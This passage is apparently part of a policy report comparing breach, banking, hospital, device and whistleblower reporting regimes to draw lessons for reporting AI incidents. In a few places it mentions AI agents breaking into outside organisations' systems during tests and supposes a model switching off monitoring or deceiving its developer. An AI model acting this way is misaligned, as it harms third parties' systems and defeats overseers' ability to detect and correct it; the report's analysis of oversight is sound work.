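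The FTC had agreed to a settlement with Uber before it knew about the second breach. It withdrew from that agreement and prepared another with more reporting obligations. According to the Justice Department, Uber itself avoided prosecution by signing an agreement that admitted its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious federal crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, according to the Justice Department.

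Sullivan appealed, arguing in part that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025. In the amended opinion that November, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) did not decide whether a person with no such duty can commit obstruction by staying silent. She found that the question made no difference here because Uber did have a duty to disclose, and the jury could not reasonably have convicted Sullivan without also finding that he had caused Uber to break it. The court also rejected his argument that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

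The case shows that an executive can face personal criminal liability for hiding a company's failure, but neither conviction was for failing to send a breach notice. Obstruction required an official proceeding already under way, and misprision required a felony, which the hackers had committed. An executive who hid a break-in by an AI agent might face neither charge if no investigation was open and no human had committed a crime. Lying to a federal agency about the break-in would still be a separate offence.

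### Reports that leave out the worst part

A company can also file a required report but understate the failure in it. In December 2020 security researchers discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, a network management program made by the US company SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations had installed the updates. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading investors about what the hackers had done to them.

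Unisys described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk, although it knew of two SolarWinds-related intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya told investors that hackers had reached a limited number of emails, but knew they had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Check Point described its intrusion only in generic terms. Mimecast left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they reached. All four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya paid $1 million, and Check Point and Mimecast each paid just under $1 million.

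These fines were about the size of California's maximum fine for failing to report an AI incident. Unisys's fine was about 0.2% of its annual revenue of roughly $2 billion.

Regulators don't normally have a list of companies to ask, but the SEC had one because all the victims used the same product. In 2021 it wrote to companies it believed were affected by the hack and offered leniency to those that volunteered what they had left out. The SEC has also become less willing to pursue these cases. In November 2025 it dropped a separate lawsuit against SolarWinds and its head of security, though a judge had already dismissed most of it.

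### When banks report too much

Banks have the opposite problem with their reports about customers. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, is designed to evade reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, and may not tell the customer about it. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report.

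Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the typical large bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. Investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, so the share they use may be higher. Banks also have an interest in showing that the duty is wasteful.

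*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how fines for failing to report can make reports less informative. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, but cannot pass on everything it knows. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it considers less suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns nothing from a report.

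Suppose a bank handles a million transactions, of which 1,000 involve money laundering, and investigators have time to examine 1,000 reports chosen at random.

| Invented example | Moderate fine | Very high fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Laundering cases among them | 600 | 900 |
| Capture rate of the reports | 60% | 90% |
| Laundering cases that investigators examine | 300 | 18 |

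The higher fine raises the capture rate from 60% to 90%, but investigators examine far fewer real cases. The example exaggerates the effect, since real investigators can search and rank reports instead of picking them at random, but it shows why a high capture rate can coincide with poor enforcement. Takáts recommends lower fines and a small fee for each report, which would give the bank a reason to leave out the weakest ones. The fee could also discourage some useful reports.

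Fines can be high enough in practice to make banks cautious. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion over failures in its money laundering controls, including failures to report suspicious transactions.

### What carries over to AI

Banks over-report and breached companies under-report mainly because reporting does much less harm to a bank. A bank reports its customers, confidentially and with protection from lawsuits, so it loses little more than staff time. A company that reports its own breach invites lawsuits and a fall in its share price. An AI developer that reports a critical safety incident faces similar risks, and California's small fine for failing to report is unlikely to prompt many defensive reports. The EU's much larger fines could prompt them for events that a developer can admit with little harm to itself. A duty to report customers who misuse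 a model would be more like the banks' duty, and heavy fines for breaking it would probably lead to many useless reports.

With so few frontier developers, one agency should be able to keep up with their reports, but researchers will struggle to measure what the companies leave out. Rice and Weber had many companies to compare, so they could estimate a reporting rate and see which companies stayed silent. With five or six developers, one company's decision could change the result completely.

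Their findings still suggest which companies to watch. The companies least likely to report weaknesses were large and needed outside capital. Frontier developers often fit both descriptions, since training the largest models takes billions of dollars. If they reported at the same 32.4% rate, a regulator that received six reports would be missing about 12 more failures. Nobody knows whether the rate would be similar, and the accounting duty was backed by annual audits, which no state will require of AI developers until 2028.

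The greatest difference is that AI has no equivalent of a restatement. A company with false accounts often has to correct them eventually, and a thief who steals customer data may expose the breach by using or selling it. The evidence of an AI failure may exist only in the developer's logs, and if the developer deletes them, nobody can later establish what it should have reported.

A requirement to keep those logs would be a partial substitute if a regulator could also re-examine past periods. The SEC's letters after the SolarWinds attack suggest how it could do this. When one developer reports that its agents escaped a test, the regulator could ask every other developer to search its records for the same failure and give a signed answer. A developer that had hidden such a failure would then have to admit it or lie in writing.

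## Do hospitals and device makers recognise and report harm?

A reporting duty can fail even when nobody hides anything. The people who see an event may not realise they have to report it, so the managers who file reports never hear of it. Hospitals are a good place to study this because they keep a record of every patient. Researchers can look for harm in those records and then check whether staff reported it.

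### Finding harm in patient records

Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, must track and analyse harm to patients. They rely heavily on incident reporting systems, in which a nurse or doctor fills in a form after something goes wrong. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, measured how much of this harm the systems record.

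The study began with a random sample of 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers picked out 420 cases with a warning sign, such as a diagnosis the patient did not have on arrival, evidence of possible harm in the notes, or a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the records of these cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. They classed 128 as serious. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting harm.

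The inspector general then asked the hospitals about each event. All 189 hospitals that replied had incident reporting systems, but those systems contained only 40 of the 293 events the replies covered, or 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

The record review made this figure possible by supplying the total number of harmful events, which a count of reports cannot provide. Reviewers look for harm whether or not anyone reported it, and they don't need the two independent lists that a capture-recapture estimate requires. The inspector general also traced individual events, so it could ask why each one was missing from the reports.

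The true capture rate could be below 14%, because reviewers cannot find harm that left no trace in the record, and staff probably didn't report much of that harm either. It could also be higher, because the inspector general asked hospitals for their reports roughly two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over.

### Why staff did not report

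The explanations came from hospital administrators, who had to judge what their staff had probably been thinking.

| What happened to the event | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| **Staff reported it** | **14%** |
| **Staff did not see it as reportable** | **62%** |
| No visible error caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
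| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| The administrator gave no reason | 2% |
| **Staff usually report such events but did not this time** | **25%** |

(Rounding explains why the figures do not add up exactly.)

If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%. Stronger protection for people who speak up, or punishment for those who knowingly keep quiet, would have done little to get the other 62% reported.

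Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of the 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a particular moment, while infections develop over days and staff see so many that they may stop thinking of them as incidents. Many staff also assumed that reports were only for mistakes, so they did not file one if nobody had done anything wrong.

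The inspector general recommended giving staff a list of potentially reportable events. This would probably help, but a list is not enough by itself. Five events in the sample were on a list of serious events widely known among medical professionals, and none of the five were in the incident systems.

Some people in the industry think the inspector general's definition of harm is too broad. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* gives the example of a stroke patient who could not swallow and developed pneumonia after staff correctly inserted a feeding tube. The example is a good reason not to blame the staff, and the inspector general agrees that harm does not always involve an error. But a hospital that never records such cases can't tell whether its patients get pneumonia from feeding tubes more often than patients elsewhere.

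### The 2025 follow-up

The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, and hospitals gave answers about 266 of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of these were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the answers were unclear for another 16%. The hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94, or 35%.

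Much of this large apparent improvement on 14% may come from the new study also counting events that hospitals found without a nurse or doctor deciding to file a report. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have picked up. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Severity can make an event harder to miss only if people recognise it as an incident.

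The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of the problem to narrow definitions of harm and recommends that federal agencies agree on common definitions. Because definitions vary, staff at one hospital may have to report an event that staff at another can ignore.

### From the hospital to the authorities

Reports in an internal incident system stay inside the hospital, so such a system is not a reporting duty in the sense used here. But hospitals also had to report some of the events in the 2025 study to an authority. Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national system. In 2018, the District of Columbia and 26 states also required reports of other events, mostly very serious ones.

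Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked the 94 captured events against these rules. Fifteen had to be reported, and the hospitals had reported five of them. They had sent four of nine required reports to the national infection system and one of eight to the states (two events had to go to both). The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm.

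The sample is so small that five in 15 is compatible with a true reporting rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The figure also makes the hospitals' reporting look better than it was, because it leaves out reportable events that they never captured. An earlier inspector general's study, which Maxwell cites, did count such events. It found that 35 of the 293 events from 2008 met state reporting rules, but hospitals had reported only three events to the states and had not identified most of the 35.

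Confusion about the rules probably explains some of this. Staff at one hospital did not report a gut infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The mistake also spared the hospital from reporting an infection acquired in its care. Earlier work by the inspector general had raised concerns that hospitals were departing from the federal definitions. Even when records show that staff misapplied a rule, reviewers can't easily tell from them whether the staff acted in good faith.

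Failure to recognise harm does not explain every missing report. The inspector general's list of its work on *Adverse Events* includes a September 2025 study that found nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalisation. Someone at the home must have known about most of those falls.

### Late reports from device makers

Medical device manufacturers have a more explicit reporting duty. They must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

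In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the report arrived.

| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
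|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but this counts undated reports as late. The true share of late reports could be from 13.6%, if every undated report was on time, to 29%, if they were all late. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky.

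Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%), according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Many late reports arrived in large batches. Reports on one glucose monitor made up 7% of all late reports, and they all arrived in the month its maker recalled it.

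In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart says the bunching suggests manufacturers had information and were not passing it on, though "maybe not in a nefarious way". Manufacturers may delay some reports while they check the facts, but other delays are harder to excuse. An investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, recounted by MedTech Dive, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA.

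Becton Dickinson explained its late reports differently. The company said that after an inspection in March 2020, it searched two million service records going back to 2018 and reported the events it found. If that is right, nobody had recognised these events as reportable when customers' devices came in for repair. The search produced valuable information, but it also helped give the company the most late reports of any manufacturer.

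This complicates one of the researchers' proposals, that the FDA or another organisation publish a list of the manufacturers or devices with the most late reports. Such a list would embarrass companies that withheld reports, but it would also give companies another reason not to search their old records. A fairer list would separate events the company found by searching old records from events it already knew about.

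The study also measures delay only for events that manufacturers eventually reported, so unlike the hospital studies, it can't provide a capture rate. Even reports that arrive on time may be of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports about devices that use AI and found that much important information was missing.

### Reports that the public could not see

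For about two decades, some device makers met their reporting duty without the public learning of the failures. The FDA's alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 1997, let makers of certain devices send the agency periodic spreadsheets of well-known problems instead of individual reports to MAUDE. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions.

The programme had a sensible purpose. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*) that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical. With a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems or sudden increases. Shuren also defended the programme, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, as a way to focus on risks the agency understood less well.

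But doctors used the public database without knowing what was missing from it. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a surgical stapler lock up during an operation and found no record of the problem in MAUDE. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Even Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

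KFF Health News uncovered the FDA's summary reporting programme in March 2019 by searching public records for indirect references to it and questioning the agency for months. The FDA ended the programme that June and released the data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including more than 66,000 involving staplers. It also found reports of 59 deaths that did not qualify for summary reporting, and only eight of those reports appeared to have been corrected in later filings.

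The 2019 story seems to have prompted action that the reports alone had not. An FDA official had used the hidden data to write about stapler failures in a medical journal in 2004, but the agency did not begin a review of stapler safety until the story ran. It began one soon afterwards, and by October 2021 it had placed staplers under stricter oversight. A regulator can therefore hold thousands of reports about a problem for years before it acts.

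Summary reporting still exists in a narrower form. Makers of more than 5,600 types of device can report malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries. The summaries appear in the public database, but someone counting entries can mistake a summary of 156 events for a single report.

California also keeps AI incident reports confidential, so outside researchers may take a lack of public reports as evidence that a model is safe, as some doctors did with staplers.

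### England's duty of candour

In England, healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the person harmed about the incident. The government introduced it for National Health Service bodies in 2014, after a public inquiry into very poor care at Stafford Hospital, and extended it to other providers in 2015. It applies to an "unintended or unexpected" incident that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or could cause death or significant harm. The provider must tell the patient or family what it knows, apologise and follow up in writing.

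The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, can prosecute providers that fail to do this, but the penalties are small. In 2020, in the first such case to reach court, a judge fined the hospital trust in Plymouth £1,600 plus costs.

The Department of Health and Social Care began a review of the duty in December 2023 and published the responses to its call for evidence in November 2024. Patients, families and health workers said compliance was uneven. They reported that some staff did not understand when the duty applied and that some providers treated it as a formality, and they criticised the regulator's monitoring. The respondents chose to take part, so their answers cannot show what share of incidents providers disclose.

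A surgeon may not regard a known complication as "unexpected", even if it has seriously injured the patient, so it may not trigger the English duty. This weakness is consistent with the American studies. But patients often know that something has gone wrong and can ask questions, a check that a confidential report to a regulator lacks. In the 2025 study, US hospitals, which had no general obligation to tell patients, informed them of only about a third of the harmful events.

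A comparable duty for AI would require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its agents had entered. This might be the organisation's only warning, since some of the organisations that Claude broke into had not detected the intrusion.

### Recognising an AI failure

The deception clause in the American AI laws requires a judgement at least as hard as the ones hospital staff got wrong. Suppose an engineer reads in a log that a model switched off a monitoring program during a task. The engineer might take this for a bug, a crude attempt to finish the task or an attempt to deceive the developer. An engineer who suspected deception would then have to judge whether it showed an increased catastrophic risk. If models often take such shortcuts, engineers may come to see them as normal, much as hospital staff did with catheter infections.

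Each extra judgement loses some events. Take 100 invented events that do meet the legal test. If engineers notice 60 of them, see possible deception in half of those and consider half of the remainder dangerous enough to mention, the legal team hears about 15:

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15

The company would then have a capture rate of 15% even if its lawyers reported everything they heard. If the law required a report whenever a model disabled its monitoring, engineers would only have to notice the event, and the lawyers would hear of 60 events.

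Lawmakers could therefore list events that an engineer can observe directly, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it or connecting to a computer outside its test environment. Like a patient's fall, these events would be easier to recognise than a slow infection. But the list would also produce more reports of harmless events, and developers would still have to train their staff to use it.

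An audit of logs could serve the same purpose as the hospital record review. Auditors would search records of a developer's test runs and internal use for warning signs, and specialists would read the flagged runs. They would then ask the developer which of the failures its own incident system contained and why the others were missing. This would show regulators what share of these failures the developer had recorded, and whether it had mainly concealed the others or failed to recognise what its staff had seen.

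The comparison's most serious limit is that the relevant AI failures may be very rare. The inspector general could use a sample of fewer than 800 patients because about a quarter of them had suffered harm. The break-ins Anthropic discovered took place in only six of 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 780 of those runs would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the six. Auditors would have to search every run with software, and could miss any kind of failure the software was not designed to find.

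Hospital records are also more dependable evidence than AI developers' logs, because hospitals need their records to treat patients and get paid, whether or not anyone investigates. An AI developer has more freedom to decide what to log and how long to keep it, and a model that deceives its developer may also leave a misleading account of what it did. Auditors and developers may disagree about what counts as deception, just as doctors disagree about whether a known side effect counts as harm, but they have far less shared experience to help them settle it. If an agent damages someone else's system, part of the evidence will be in that system and not in the developer's logs.

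AI developers have some advantages over hospitals. They employ specialists to look for dangerous behaviour, while a nurse has to fit incident reports around patient care. They can also use software to search every log as it is written, so their capture rate need not be as low as 14%.

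## Do insiders speak, and does speaking expose the failure?

Several employees usually know about a large corporate fraud, and some help carry it out. Frauds discovered at listed companies nearly always lead to lawsuits and press coverage, so researchers can trace who exposed them. Finance research therefore provides some of the best evidence on whether insiders reveal what a company hides.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

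*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders jointly accused a company of misleading them. Lawyers file these suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that came out, as well as many weak claims. To remove the weak claims, they dropped cases that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They also left out foreign companies and those with less than $750 million in assets. That left 216 cases, which companies almost always settled without admitting guilt.

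The researchers then read about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the chain of events that exposed each fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for warning about Enron's accounts, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal.

In roughly a third of the cases, the company's managers or board revealed the fraud, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Other people exposed the remaining 152 frauds.

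| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Others | about 5% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but only 17% of the total. That figure may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or short seller who then got the credit. The media mattered more in the biggest cases. When the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to almost a quarter.

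Employees exposed fraud more often where they could earn a reward for it. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries.

These percentages imply only about 20 health care cases, so a handful of people account for the difference, though a difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. The researchers checked whether employees were more likely to speak in regulated industries generally, or in companies with fewer layers of management, and neither explained the gap. The rewards did not seem to attract bad cases, since a smaller share of the lawsuits against health care companies was frivolous.

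### Frauds that nobody detects

A study of exposed frauds cannot show how many stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that number using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

Andersen had audited Enron, along with about a fifth of all large listed US companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar scandals. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

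Suppose that 1% of other companies turned out to have an old fraud, compared with 3% of Andersen's former clients. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny found at most a third of it:

1% / 3% ≈ 33%

The result is a maximum because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. If it found only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, then 3.75% of those clients would have committed fraud, and ordinary scrutiny would have found about 27% of the frauds (1 / 3.75).

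The best estimate from the real data was also 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. Different definitions of misconduct gave results between 29% and 52%. On this basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which may seem surprising given the firm's reputation. Earlier research found that these clients had to correct their accounts no more often than similar companies with other auditors. If they were more dishonest, ordinary scrutiny works better than the estimate suggests.

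Putting the two studies together gives a rough capture rate for employees. They exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If a third of all frauds become known, employees expose about 4% of the total:

12% × 33% ≈ 4%

The figure is about 6% if we use the 47% detection rate that the later study found for securities fraud in general. Both figures leave out employees who persuaded a manager to stop a fraud quietly and those who secretly tipped off a journalist.

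Rice and Weber found that 32.4% of companies had reported their accounting weaknesses, but they studied only companies whose errors eventually came out. Their figure is therefore better compared with the 12% of known frauds that employees exposed than with 4%. Even that comparison is rough, because an accounting weakness is less damaging to admit than a fraud.

### Tips that stay inside the company

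Employees play a much larger role in surveys of fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times the share found by internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly 24% of the frauds (43% × 55%).

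But these are mostly frauds against the employer, such as false invoices and stolen goods, so management usually wants to know about them. An employee who reveals that management has deceived investors, however, is opposing management.

The tips also include those that never leave the company. Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor first (32%). Someone alerted the media after the discovery in only 1% of cases, and employers referred just over half of the cases to law enforcement. A fraud can therefore count as detected in this survey even if the public and the authorities don't know about it.

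The survey is still useful evidence on internal channels. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with such channels probably had better overall controls, which could explain part of the difference. An AI company's internal channel might likewise help it correct failures sooner, even if nobody outside learns of them.

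### What rewards and protections change

The difference between health care and other industries suggests that rewards work, but a change in the rewards is a better test. US appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, making rewards easier to win in some parts of the country than in others. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used these rulings in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* to study what happens when the financial incentive to speak rises.

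Whistleblowers responded to the extra money by filing more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, the shares joined and settled should have fallen.

The evidence for legal protection is less convincing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees who reported fraud at listed companies new protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it affected how often employees exposed fraud. Their study ends in 2004, so it could capture only the law's early effects. In the same study, auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

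A ban on retaliation may also protect employees less than it appears to, because an employee who loses a job has to prove why and then wait for a court. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when US states increased unemployment benefits, a more dependable form of help. These benefits would do little for an AI engineer with millions of dollars in shares at stake, but the result suggests that reducing the cost of dismissal can persuade people to speak.

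Once an employee has spoken, enforcement tends to be faster and harsher. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) compared US false-accounting cases with and without an employee whistleblower. In cases with a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Some of this difference may be because employees report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

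### How many tips lead to a case

The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). But two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 that year to about 15,000 in 2025.

In the same year, the SEC made awards in 31 enforcement actions, or about one for every 480 tips from everyone else. This ratio understates how useful tips are, because awards often come years after the tip, several people may report the same fraud, and the SEC pays only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. One whistleblower helped investigators understand a complicated set of transactions but got nothing, at least at first, because the SEC had not collected any money from the defendants.

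Still, most tips cannot lead to a case. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2026 financial year. Even if each had started with a different tip, only about 2% of 15,000 tips would have led to a case.

A tip that contributed to a successful case may not have started it. In 2025 the SEC paid about $2 million to a person whose information led it to open an investigation into a continuing fraud. Others received awards for helping with investigations already under way. A count of awards therefore overstates how many hidden failures insiders revealed, although it also leaves out useful tips that earned no award.

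Award totals vary greatly from year to year. They fell from $255 million in the 2024 financial year to about $60 million in 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) reports that they then rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards. A few people receive most of the money. Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded in the 2026 financial year by August.

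So an employee deciding whether to speak has a small chance of a large payment. But employees have a reason to report quickly, because the SEC can pay less to people who delay without good cause. It reduced eight awards for such delays in 2025.

### What speaking costs

Whistleblowers can suffer greatly for bringing a case, even when they win. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had helped bring successful False Claims Act cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally.

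The cases usually took years. Many of the insiders described damaged careers, family conflict and illnesses they attributed to stress. The median reward was about $3 million, but most of the insiders felt that the money was small compared with what they had been through. Beri and Baker note that although the law offered all of them a reward, their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

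Employees who exposed fraud had similar experiences in the study by Dyck and colleagues. The employee hid their identity in 37% of the 27 cases the researchers examined in detail. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had been given very different work. Some also had to change industry or move to another town. Three received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but only after five to ten years.

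In about a third of the cases with a named employee, the person seems to have been motivated not just by conscience or money but by wanting to avoid legal liability for the fraud. An engineer who has to sign a false AI safety statement could have the same personal reason to speak.

### Ranbaxy: false reports to a regulator

The Indian drug company Ranbaxy sold generic medicines in the United States and had to send the FDA test data showing that they were equivalent to the originals and stayed stable in storage. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the company, checked this data at his boss's request and found that staff had invented much of it. Senior executives learned of his findings but did not correct the problem. He resigned in 2005 and that August began writing to the FDA under a false name.

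The FDA already had Ranbaxy's reports, but Thakur told the agency they were false and said where to look for proof. Inspectors visited one of the company's main factories in early 2006, and federal agents searched its New Jersey offices a year later. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008, three years after Thakur first wrote to the agency.

In May 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests and failing to report promptly that batches of one drug had failed testing. The company had a duty to report throughout, but its violations came to light only because an insider, Thakur, revealed them. He received about $48 million.

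### Theranos: a test of the wrong machine

The US company Theranos claimed that its devices could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Like other American laboratories, it regularly had to analyse samples from outside organisations, which compared its answers with those of other laboratories. Tyler Shultz, an employee, realised that Theranos was reporting results from other companies' conventional machines. These results could look good even if Theranos's own devices were inaccurate.

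Shultz complained to New York's health department under a false name in March 2014. The next month he wrote to Theranos's chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and then resigned. He later became a source for John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal. His parents reportedly spent more than $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos threatened to sue him.

In September 2015, Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, complained to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days, and the Journal published its first investigation in October. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. These sanctions came ten months after Cheung's complaint but more than two years after Shultz's.

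Both had useful knowledge, though neither was senior or knew everything about the company. Cheung's complaint described practices that inspectors could check against the laboratory's records. AI evaluations could fail in a similar way if a developer reported test results from one version of a model and released another. An employee who knew which version had been tested could reveal the difference.

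### Twitter: a disputed account

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert, as its head of security in late 2020 and dismissed him in January 2022. Since 2011, an FTC order had required Twitter to maintain a security programme and have outside assessors review it every two years.

In July 2022 Zatko told the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department that Twitter had never complied with the order. He said that around half of its employees could reach sensitive live systems, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. The Washington Post and CNN published his claims in August, and he testified before the Senate in September.

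Twitter said that Zatko's account was inaccurate and that it had dismissed him for poor performance. Elon Musk bought the company in October and soon dismissed about half its staff, so it is hard to tell what the disclosure itself changed. More than two years after the disclosure, no regulator had publicly brought a case over Zatko's main claims.

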